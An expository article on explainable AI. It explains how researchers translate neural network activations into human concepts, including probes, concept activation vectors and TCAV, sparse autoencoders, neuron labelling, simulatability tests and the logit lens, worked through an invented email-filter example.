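# Translating what AI systems measure internally into concepts their users understand

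## What has to be translated, and what makes a translation good?

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence try to make the outputs of AI systems intelligible to the people who build or use them. Much of this work is translation. A neural network, the kind of system behind most current AI, turns an input into an output through long chains of arithmetic. Its users think in concepts such as "urgent" or "striped", and in reasons built from those concepts. To understand why a system marked a scan as suspicious, they therefore need the arithmetic translated into concepts. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) calls this step "a critical bottleneck". It gives the example of a radiologist, who needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features and learns little from a list of influential pixels.

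### What a network computes

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The list that a layer produces for one input, or for one word of a text, is called an activation, and each neuron supplies one number. After the last layer, a function called the softmax turns the final numbers into probabilities, as *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) explains. The largest probability often serves as the system's confidence. Engineers can also compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if one of the numbers changed slightly. Many importance scores for parts of the input are calculated from gradients. Activations, importance scores and confidence values are all internal measures, meaning numbers computed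 on the way to what the user sees.

Few of these numbers come with a name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers design how a model learns but not what it learns. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, and nothing requires a single number to match a word people use. The standard example is a neuron in an image model, Inception v1, that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited such cases in concluding that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

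That conclusion now looks too strong. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons adds the name "John" in texts about the Gospel of John and also in texts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The standard automated description of when that neuron fires leaves the name out.

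Naming every neuron would still leave most of the translation undone, because a model uses so many of them at a time. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in one model and raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The remaining 7.8% still amount to 320 neurons per layer for each word or piece of a word. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Nobody can read an explanation with hundreds of terms per layer, so a person or a method has to choose among the neurons and combine them.

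### An invented email filter

A small example makes the problem easier to handle. Suppose an email filter flags a message as suspicious when

2 × (time pressure) + 2 × (attachment request) − 3 × (known sender) > 0,

where each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A concept is a property that people can recognise and name. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) adds that humans set its meaning: the letters of an email are data, whereas "time pressure" depends on what readers count as pressure. The filter can meet only eight kinds of message.

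| Known sender | Time pressure | Attachment request | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | no |
| no | yes | no | 2 | yes |
| no | no | yes | 2 | yes |
| no | yes | yes | 4 | yes |
| yes | no | no | −3 | no |
| yes | yes | no | −1 | no |
| yes | no | yes | −1 | no |
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | yes |

A stranger's message needs only one of the two warning signs, and a known sender's message needs both. The gradient of the score with respect to time pressure is 2. The usual logistic function would convert a score of 1 to 73% confidence and a score of 4 to 98%.

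A real filter would hold thousands of numbers for each word instead of such a formula, and it would represent time pressure only as a pattern across many of those numbers. Researchers would first have to recover everything that is easy to read in the table.

### Features, probes and autoencoders

Such a filter receives text as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each stand for a word or passage. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words or passages with similar uses. "Reply by noon" and "I need this today" share no words, but their embeddings would probably be similar.

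Deeper inside the model, researchers look for features. A feature is a neuron, or a fixed weighted mix of neurons called a direction, that responds to some pattern, whether or not people have a name for it. One feature of the filter might respond to same-day deadlines and another to an odd mixture of punctuation and greetings. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) call a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

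When researchers already have a concept in mind, the simplest tool is a linear probe. They collect the activations **x** for examples with and without the concept, then fit weights **w** and a constant *b* so that the score **w**·**x** + *b* is high for examples with the concept and low for the rest. The basic version in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages the weighted sum **w**·**x** over all the words in a text, which gives one number for the whole text. To probe the filter for time pressure, a researcher would run a few hundred labelled messages through it and fit **w** to the resulting activations. Concept activation vectors are closely related and come from the same kind of comparison. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that Bürger and colleagues trained on true and false statements. With some preprocessing, it told true statements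 from false ones with 94% accuracy, using the activations of layer 12 in Llama-3-8B, a small language model.

A successful probe shows only that information is present in a network, and Barez and colleagues urge care in drawing conclusions from that. For example, a probe might recover the language a message was written in from the filter's activations, even if the language didn't affect what the filter flagged.

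A sparse autoencoder needs no concept in advance. It is a second network that rewrites an activation **x** as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. An encoder turns **x** into a longer list **z** in which almost every entry is zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation **x̂** from **z**. In one common version, training minimises

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large entries in **z**, which pushes most of them to zero, more strongly as λ grows. To label a feature, researchers usually show another language model the texts on which the feature is strongest and ask it what the texts have in common. The labels that Peng and colleagues list include "Byzantine Empire", "Meningitis symptoms" and "Something that ends in 'it'". Applied to the filter, this method might produce separate features for deadlines and for requests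 for files, though nobody had specified either. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons are as sparse a set of features as autoencoders provide, which makes it less clear that the extra network is always worth training.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation in words produced with any of these tools needs three separate tests. It is faithful if it is true of what the model represents or computes. It is plausible if it convinces a human reader. It is useful if the reader can do something with it, such as predict the system's next output, correct the system or contest a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for separating faithfulness from plausibility. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add usefulness,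 which they call actionability. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in their technical review, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, assessing 138 studies separately for interpretable meaning, faithfulness to the mechanism and utility.

Suppose a colleague, who is a known sender, emails to ask for a signed contract by five o'clock. The message scores 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the filter flags it. The recipient then reads that the message was flagged because the filter did not recognise the sender. This is false, because the filter did recognise the sender, which lowered the score. But most people would believe it, since strangers are a familiar danger in email. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation like this may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes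 the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

"The score exceeded the threshold" is faithful, but the recipient can do nothing with it. A printout of every activation is also faithful, but useless to nearly everyone. A better explanation would be "The message presses for time and asks for an attachment. From a sender you know, neither alone would have been enough." This is true, and it shows what the colleague could change. The second sentence matters because, as *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) argues, people fill the gaps in an explanation with their own assumptions. Without that sentence, the recipient might conclude that the filter flags every urgent message from a colleague, when such a message scores only −1.

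An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Suppose that nearly all the urgent messages in one inbox happen to contain spelling mistakes. "The filter flags bad spelling" would then predict most flags correctly, although no term in the formula concerns spelling. It would fail the first time someone corrected the spelling of a flagged message and sent it again. Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if it leaves the reader with a picture of the system that further observations do not contradict, and they treat faithfulness as helpful but not necessary. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold instead that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The spelling example suggests that both are partly right, because a false explanation may be good enough for predicting familiar cases, but anyone who wants to change the system or challenge a decision needs a true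 one.

Each test needs its own evidence. Human approval cannot establish faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could see whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. A faithful explanation of a bad decision should look odd, and a developer looking for faults wants to see that oddity. Researchers therefore often test faithfulness by changing the input and watching the output, but reasonable checks of this kind can conflict. For example, a stranger's urgent request for an attachment might score 4 and be flagged, with "time pressure" as the explanation. If a tester removes the time pressure, the score drops to 2 and the flag stays, so the explanation seems to fail a check of whether time pressure was necessary for the flag. If the tester removes the attachment request instead, the score again drops to 2 and the flag stays, so the explanation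 seems to pass a check of whether time pressure was enough for the flag. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces such conflicts to differences over what an explanation claims, which comparisons bear on the claim and how to combine the results. Its case study concerns the notices that tell consumers why a lender refused them credit, where the choice of check affects real applicants.

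Plausibility depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that an explanation full of technical vocabulary may convince a layperson while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning. A reader who finds an explanation satisfying also may not understand the system any better. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes satisfaction from understanding and from performance, and describes the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to overrate their grasp of complex systems. A stricter test is whether people can predict the system's output after reading explanations of it, which researchers call simulatability. For the filter, one would ask people what happens to an urgent message from a stranger and count the right answers.

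### Who needs the translation

The developer of the filter wants to find and repair faults, so the weights are the right level of detail. Changing −3 to −4 would bring the colleague's message down to 0 and let it through, along with every other message from a known sender. An auditor wants to know how the filter behaves across all messages, for instance whether it holds up those from job applicants, who are nearly always strangers and nearly always attach a file or ask for one. The everyday user must decide whether to open a single flagged message. Orgad and colleagues similarly assign developers analyses of individual data points and methods for changing behaviour, auditors system-level summaries, and end users a high-level rationale in human terms. They also list domain experts such as clinicians, who need explanations tied to the features their profession works with.

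Giving one group an explanation designed for another can do harm. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) reports that dense information about a model can overload non-technical users, and cites a study in which even data scientists overtrusted the charts from popular explanation tools. According to research reviewed in *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), an explanation that does not suit its readers can lead them to rely on a system when they should not, even if the underlying evidence is technically correct.

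The differences between audiences reflect a more basic question about what an explanation is for. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2023) reviewed nine papers that link the internal representations of neural networks to concepts people understand. It found the goal of this work ambiguous, because some of it is meant to explain the trained model and some to give people explanations they can act on in the field where the model is used. In one of the reviewed experiments, a network classifies a picture as a bedroom and not a stable because it contains a person and a bed. This describes the network's associations, and Holmberg and colleagues stress that it is not a causal account of bedrooms. In another, players' jerseys mattered more than the ball for recognising basketball, which is useful for understanding the model but would mislead someone trying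 to understand the sport. The review also found few user studies, although the methods depend on people drawing the right inferences from what they see.

The email filter example has the same ambiguity. "It presses for time and asks for an attachment" explains why the filter flagged the colleague's message. But the recipient may want to know whether the message is dangerous, and even a perfectly faithful account of the filter does not settle that.

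## How are activations matched to concepts that people already have?

To match activations to concepts, researchers can start from a concept, collect examples of it and look for a corresponding direction in the activations. They can also start from a feature inside the model, see what makes it respond and look for a name for it. Both methods produce claims, such as "this layer represents time pressure", that can be false.

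### From a concept to a direction

Been Kim and colleagues introduced the standard way of starting from a concept in 2018. Suppose that a more realistic email filter has a layer of just two neurons, and that a researcher wants to know whether the filter uses time pressure. The researcher runs two sets of messages through it, one urgent and one not, and records the activations. Say the average activation is (3, 1) for the urgent messages and (1, 1) for the others. The simplest concept activation vector, or CAV, is the difference between the two averages:

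(3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0).

In this layer, urgency raises the first neuron's activation and doesn't change the second's. Kim and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets and took the direction at right angles to its boundary. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) recommends the difference of averages. For the same computing time, this method gives vectors at least as stable as a classifier's, and the paper cites a comparison in which it ran about 46 times as fast as one common classifier.

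Like any probe, a CAV may pick up information that the filter never uses, so Kim and colleagues added a second step, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). For each message **x** that the filter flags, the researcher takes the gradient of the output with respect to the activation and multiplies it by the CAV **v**:

S(**x**) = ∇g(**x**) · **v**,

where g is the part of the network that comes after the layer. This sensitivity is the rate at which the output would change if the activation moved slightly in the direction of urgency. The TCAV score is the share of messages whose sensitivity is positive. A score near 1 means that the concept mostly pushes messages towards a flag, a score near 0 means that it mostly pushes against one, and a score around 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

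Here are five invented messages, with sensitivities for two slightly different CAVs.

| Message | Gradient | Sensitivity with **v** = (2, 0) | Sensitivity with **v** = (2, −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.3) | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| B | (0.4, −1.0) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| C | (0.01, 0.9) | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| D | (0.02, 0.8) | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| E | (−0.3, 0.2) | −0.60 | −0.62 |
| **TCAV score** | | **0.8** | **0.4** |

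With the first vector, four of the five sensitivities are positive, and the researcher would report that time pressure usually pushes messages towards a flag. The second vector is what the researcher would get if a fresh sample of ordinary messages averaged (1, 1.1) instead of (1, 1). It differs from the first by less than three degrees. Although the filter hasn't changed, the sensitivities for messages C and D become negative, the score drops to 0.4, and the researcher would now report that time pressure tends slightly to push messages away from a flag.

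The score also doesn't depend on how large the sensitivities are. Message A's sensitivity is fifty times message C's, but the two count equally. If every gradient were a thousand times smaller, the score would still be 0.8, even though time pressure would hardly affect the output.

### More examples steady the vector but not always the score

Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a TCAV score can be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Examples of a concept are scarce, and a typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50. Random examples to compare them with are easy to get. Wenkmann and Garreau proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that the variance of a concept activation vector (CAV) falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They tested this on models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text, raising N from 10 to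 300 and computing 50 vectors at each size. The variance of the vectors fell as predicted in all four cases, but the variance of the TCAV scores stayed roughly constant in most settings.

The cause is inputs like messages C and D. If a message's gradient is (0, 1), at right angles to the true CAV of (2, 0), its true sensitivity is zero, and the measured value consists entirely of sampling error in the vector's second entry. Four times as many examples would halve the typical error, say from 0.1 to 0.05, but the error would still be equally likely to be positive or negative, so the hard vote would still be random. Message C has a true sensitivity of 0.02, so enough examples would eventually settle its sign, but only once the error in the second entry fell well below 0.02. Such borderline messages don't cancel each other out, because they all depend on the same vector, as when C and D flipped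 together.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the hard vote with a graded one. Their score is the average of

Φ(α S(**x**)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The number α sets how steep the rise is. With α = 2, the vote of message C moves from 0.52 to 0.44 when the vector changes, instead of from 1 to 0, and the score for all five messages moves from 0.62 to 0.59. As α grows, the graded votes approach hard ones and the original TCAV score returns.

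A natural choice of α is to divide each input's sensitivity by its own standard error before applying Φ. The vote then equals the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, provided that the errors are normally distributed and nothing is known about the sensitivity in advance. A researcher could tell a user that a vote of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the concept pushes this prediction upwards. This choice doesn't remove the problem completely, because the standard error shrinks as examples accumulate, which makes the curve steeper. For a concept with no effect, the vote is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, however large the sample. The variance of that vote is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the hard vote. With a fixed α, the vote for such a concept would approach one half as data accumulated, but it would no longer be the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

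The two papers disagree about how to use a fixed number of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau advise splitting them into batches, computing a score from each and averaging, as Kim and colleagues did, because an average of *s* independent scores has only 1/*s* of the variance of one. Schnoor and colleagues reply that smaller batches give noisier vectors, which pulls the average towards 0.5. If the full sample puts a sensitivity two standard errors above zero, a single vector gives the right sign 98% of the time. When the sample is split into four, the sensitivity is only one standard error above zero in each batch, so the average score drops to 0.84 and a real effect looks weaker than it is. With a suitable α, one vector fitted to all the examples reproduces the batch average with about a third less variance.

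If their model of the errors is roughly right, there is little reason to split the sample. They tested it on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten classes and 250 fresh draws of the examples for each setting, and the graded score matched to the batch average was the steadiest of the four methods. The test also makes the instability look less alarming, because the variance of the class scores fell with more examples for every method, including the hard vote, though usually more slowly than the variance of the vectors. Grading the votes hardly changed the ranking of the concepts, so a developer who wants to know the most important concept may never notice the difference. But an auditor who reports a score of "0.8" should take it into account, as should anyone who uses TCAV scores as a reward in training.

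### Concepts that come in degrees

Some concepts, such as the size of a cell's nucleus, are quantities, while others, such as stripes, are mostly either present or absent. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller proposed regression concept vectors for quantities in 2018, in work on breast cancer images. The researcher measures the concept in every image and fits a linear formula that predicts the measurement from the activation, instead of separating two groups.

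Suppose three tissue images have average nucleus areas of 40, 60 and 80 square micrometres, and activations of (1, 4), (2, 6) and (3, 4). The formula

area = 20 × (first neuron) + 20

fits all three exactly, so the concept vector points along the first neuron, and one step in that direction corresponds to 20 square micrometres. If the gradient of the tumour score is (0.03, −0.01), such a step raises the score by about 0.03. A pathologist can make sense of that sentence, because it connects the model's output to a quantity that pathologists already measure. The check on the vector changes too. Instead of asking how often a classifier is right, researchers ask how much of the variation in nucleus area the formula explains in images that played no part in the fit.

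This method needs no set of "non-concept" examples, which removes one arbitrary choice, but it does need a measurement of the concept. Time pressure, for example, has no standard unit, although hours until the deadline might work if the sign is reversed. And if large nuclei in the sample also tend to have irregular outlines, the regression cannot separate size from shape.

### Does the vector stand for the concept?

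A CAV fitted to two sets of examples represents the concept relative to the comparison set the researcher chose. Suppose the ordinary messages in the first example were all newsletters, with an average activation of (1, 3). The CAV would then be (2, −2), only A and B would have positive sensitivities, and the TCAV score would be 0.4. Adding more newsletters would make the researcher more confident in that score, but the vector would still represent the difference between urgent messages and newsletters, and urgency is only part of that difference.

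Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, call the choice of non-concept data "rather arbitrary" and show that TCAV scores can be manipulated. Using a small image classifier, they chose in advance which sign the sensitivities of each class should have, then searched for a concept vector that produced those signs as often as possible. This let them push the TCAV scores towards 0 or 1. The attack manipulates the vector directly, so it doesn't show that somebody could get the same result by picking convenient non-concept images. Still, a company that must convince an auditor that its filter ignores job applications could try many sets of non-concept data and report the most favourable result. The auditor could prevent this by fixing the set beforehand.

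Examples chosen in good faith can still give misleading scores. In the bird test of α-TCAV, some attributes were more common in certain species. A vector computed from the pooled examples could therefore partly represent the species, a problem that smoothing the votes cannot correct. Its scores sometimes differed considerably from those of a vector that compared birds with and without the attribute within each species.

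Researchers have usually relied on the accuracy of the classifier, or probe, to show that a CAV captures the intended concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found that accuracy is weak evidence of this. They tested probes for 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, on ResNet50, a standard image classifier. For horses, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without. They then collected pictures without horses that this probe wrongly classified as containing them, and trained a second probe to recognise those pictures, using no pictures of horses. They tested both probes on pictures with and without horses. Averaged over all 148 concepts, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the probes trained without the concept 74%. Guessing would give 50%, so the probes trained without the concept achieved 24 of the 31 percentage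 points that the ordinary probes gained over guessing.

The two kinds of vector also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. Some of this overlap comes from the design, since the ordinary probe selected the other probe's examples. Some may also come from visual resemblance. Mistaking a cow for a horse is more reasonable than mistaking a bale of hay for one, because cows and horses look alike. But pictures generated to match the vectors suggest that the vectors also respond a good deal to a concept's usual surroundings. The vector for "car" responded to roads and vegetation. The vector for "building" often relied on an upper corner of the image, perhaps as a sign that the photograph was taken outdoors.

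Accuracy on the training examples is even less informative. The layer has far more numbers than there were examples, so all 148 concepts could be separated perfectly. The fix is to use examples in which the concept and the features that usually accompany it appear separately. For the email filter, if urgent messages tend to be short, the researcher needs long urgent messages and short non-urgent ones. For images, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes to match the outline of the object, and the "car" vector then responded more to shiny metal than to roads.

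The vectors still capture something about their concepts. In the same study, moving activations along the "dog" vector raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, while the scores of most other classes rose about half the time. In several late layers, however, the effect for dogs mostly disappeared, even though linear probes can usually read information more easily in later layers. A probe can evidently find a concept in a layer where the corresponding direction has little effect on the output.

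### From a feature to a name

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that when researchers discover a direction automatically, they have to look closely at it to find out what it represents. Researchers who have trained a probe for "horse" already have a name for its direction, so they rarely check. Starting from a discovered direction avoids this problem and can turn up concepts that nobody thought to test, but the difficulty is then in choosing the right name.

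The oldest method described here is network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced for image models in 2017. It names channels, which are grids of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in a picture. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as comparing channels with annotated image regions. People outline dogs, wheels, grass and so on in a large collection of pictures, and a program measures how well each outline overlaps with the area where a channel responds strongly. If a channel responds strongly over 100 pixels, the outlined dog covers 150 and the two share 80, the overlap is 80 of the 170 pixels covered by either, or 47%. The concept with the highest overlap across the collection becomes the channel's name, provided the overlap is large enough. The method can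 only assign concepts that people have outlined, so a channel that responds to things about to fall over can't be given that name unless someone has outlined such things.

Asking people for names directly gives a larger vocabulary. Researchers compute a heatmap of the regions that most influence a prediction, ask annotators what they see there and count how often each answer occurs with each prediction. But as the α-TCAV paper points out, a heatmap shows where the influence lies, not what the model has detected there. If the highlighted region is a horse's head, most annotators will probably write "horse" or "head", even if the model responds to the bridle.

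Language models usually write the labels for text features, and these labels need checking too. If a label is right, a reader who knows only the label should be able to predict when the feature will be active. In a simulation test, a language model reads the label and estimates how strongly the feature responds to new text. The score is typically the correlation between these estimates and the real values.

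Suppose a feature of the email filter is labelled "same-day deadlines". Its real values on five messages are 9, 7, 0, 0 and 4, and the estimates based on the label are 10, 8, 0, 0 and 0. The fifth message is a complaint about a late train, so the label has missed an entire kind of message that activates the feature. The correlation between the real and estimated values is still high, at 0.91, and barely reflects this omission.

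Tigges and colleagues used several tests on their descriptions of neurons. Besides simulation, they used detection, which generally means picking out the texts on which a neuron is active, and input synthesis, which means writing new texts that ought to activate it. They also tested whether descriptions could tell apart a neuron's different "modes", or kinds of use. One of their neurons usually concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Writing new texts is a good way to catch labels that are too broad. If a feature's label is just "deadlines", a model might write about a deadline that passed in 1987, and the feature's failure to activate would show that the label is too broad.

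A label based on a neuron's strongest activations may also fail to describe its weaker ones. Cammarata describes a neuron whose strongest activations concern the *Titanic*, while weaker ones concern sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technologies of the time. An automated tool also reported unrelated functions for this neuron because it analyzed only the preceding text, when often the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear.

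Researchers need to compare high label scores with those from a baseline, such as a network with random weights. If the same labelling procedure produces labels that score equally well on that network, the scores are not evidence of what the trained network learned.

### Does a single neuron have one meaning?

Estimates of how many neurons are interpretable depend heavily on the quality of the tools. In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In Anthropic's study of a small language model that year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In October 2026, Cammarata reported that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, which reverses the accepted view. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

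Cammarata's explanation is that neurons grow by association. One neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Such a neuron seems to mix unrelated things if we see only the end result, but each step in its growth makes sense. The essay has a similarly ordinary explanation for the famous neuron that detects cat faces and car fronts. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the neuron responds to a V shape that both have in common.

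Cammarata admits that the percentages depend on judgement. They change with how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it, and with what counts as "one thing", such as whether a neuron that responds to the same idiom in two languages is responding to one thing or two. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's don't necessarily conflict, since someone could know the meaning of 90% of the words in a language and still be unable to follow a conversation in it.

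Anthropic's November 2026 study gives the claim firmer support because it tests specific objections, partly by intervening in the models. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a name found in one layer usually works in another. Making a model get a fact wrong generally requires changing many neurons, but most of the neurons involved represent concepts related to the fact. They also found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron may still contribute different things on different occasions, as the Colorado neuron seems to do. The finding may be enough for explaining a particular output, provided that the neuron's label fits that occasion.

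Named neurons are also useful in practice, which suggests that their names are accurate and not merely plausible. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as expected, since the neurons needed no such examples. The neurons also steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

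### Which concepts help someone predict the model?

All the tests so far concern one concept or feature at a time, whereas an explanation usually needs several. For sets of features that rebuild the activation, as a sparse autoencoder's do, Kůr and colleagues prove a useful guarantee:

output error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

where both errors are averages (root mean squares) over many inputs, and L is the most by which the later layers can magnify a change in the activation. If the rebuilt activations are off by 0.1 and L is 5, the outputs computed from them are off by at most 0.5. This limits how much of the model's behaviour the features can miss. It has no bearing on whether the names are right, or whether anybody understands them.

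Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, tested features and names together by simulatability. The models to be explained sorted short texts into classes. In one task they had to tell a person's occupation from a biography; in others, whether a film review was positive, or which emotion a tweet expressed. A typical run had three phases:

1. The reader received a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that mattered most for each class.
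2. The reader studied example texts with the model's answers. Some versions added the concepts behind each answer.
3. The reader predicted the model's answers to new texts, without any explanations, since these could give the answers away.

The readers were language models. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, was the reader in 24,560 different settings, for about seven dollars in total. A study of this size with people would not have been feasible.

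Poché and colleagues compared five ways of extracting concepts from a late layer. Two of them, principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD), capture as much information as possible in a few directions. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions that vary independently of each other. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) builds each activation by adding concepts together without subtracting any, so it requires activations without negative numbers. The fifth was a sparse autoencoder. They also tested two baselines, one with no explanation and one that treated each neuron as a concept.

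| Method | Win rate against no explanation | Win rate against single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| NMF | 65% | 53% |
| ICA | 57% | 53% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 57% | 52% |
| Single neurons | 53% | – |
| PCA | 47% | 43% |
| SVD | 44% | 40% |

PCA and SVD did worse than no explanation, although SVD scores well on several of the usual measures of concept quality. This is a good reason to test whether explanations help instead of assuming they do. Single neurons, in the second column, came close to all three of the best methods, which is relevant to the later work on neurons. In a smaller comparison with three different language models as readers, single neurons ranked second for two of the models. The margins are slim and the autoencoder was not the latest design, so the table doesn't show which of the leading methods is best, but it suggests that the more complex methods improved little on single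 neurons.

The naming method also made a difference. The simpler method listed the five words that activated a concept most strongly. The other used OpenAI's o1, a more powerful language model, to propose labels and example sentences, and gave each concept the label whose sentences activated it most. The word lists performed better overall. Poché and colleagues believe that naming is now the main bottleneck for explanations of this kind.

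Such a test can easily go wrong. When the classes had their real names, explanations made no detectable difference. GPT-4o-mini could recognise a surgeon's biography without help and apparently didn't use the concepts. The explanations clearly improved its predictions only when the researchers replaced "surgeon" with a label like "Class_0". Studies with human readers could easily run into the same problem, since people also know what a surgeon is. We also don't know whether people would rank the methods in the same order. Language models have tracked human results in some earlier work, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that this holds here.

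## How can activations be turned into free text?

Even when concepts are well named, the user gets a list of them rather than a sentence. Three methods turn an activation into words directly. The logit lens produces likely next words, an activation oracle answers questions about the activation, and a natural language autoencoder writes a short description of it. All three work on language models, so from here on we'll treat the email filter as a language model that reads a message piece by piece and then writes "flag" or "pass".

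### The logit lens

A language model writes by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A fixed table of weights converts the last layer's activation into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist applied the same conversion to the activations of earlier layers, which gives the tokens the model would predict if the remaining layers were skipped.

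Suppose the filter's input so far is "This invoice is", and the activation at a middle layer is (2, 1). The table's entries are (1.5, 0) for "urgent", (0, 1) for "ready" and (−1, 0) for "lunch". Multiplying each entry by the activation gives scores of 3, 1 and −2, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 88%, 12% and less than 1%. The model's top prediction for the next word at this layer is therefore "urgent".

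In the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, the lens sometimes showed nonsense in the earliest layers and words of the right kind in later ones. The guesses often settled well before the last layer. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". But when the model had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in a text, "plasma" became the top guess only in the last layers. The model must have carried the word through the earlier layers in a form that the lens could not show. nostalgebraist warned that the lens probably misses other information too.

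The lens also needs the middle layers to encode predictions in roughly the same format as the last layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. The trained version in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which fits a small correction for each layer, did give interpretable results there. Anthropic has since developed a Jacobian lens, which finds the pattern of activity for each word in the vocabulary that makes the model more likely to use that word later. According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, the method multiplies the activation by the Jacobian (a table of how later activations respond to small changes in this one), normalises the result and converts it into word scores as usual.

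These lenses all produce separate words. "Today", "invoice" and "urgent" would suggest that the filter has registered time pressure, but the reader has to guess how the words fit together.

### Activation oracles

Language models are good at writing text, so one approach is to insert an activation into a model's prompt and ask the model what the activation means. Researchers first tried this with models that had not been trained for the task. To train a model for it, they needed activations whose content they already knew, but they had no direct way to look up that content.

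Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, solved this by choosing the content themselves. They put an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, in front of an ordinary message and ran both through the target model. GPT wrote questions and answers about the instruction, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Pan and colleagues then inserted activations from the run into a copy of the target model and trained the copy to answer the questions correctly. For the email filter, a researcher might add "The sender needs this within the hour" to the prompt and train the copy to answer "Is the sender in a hurry?"

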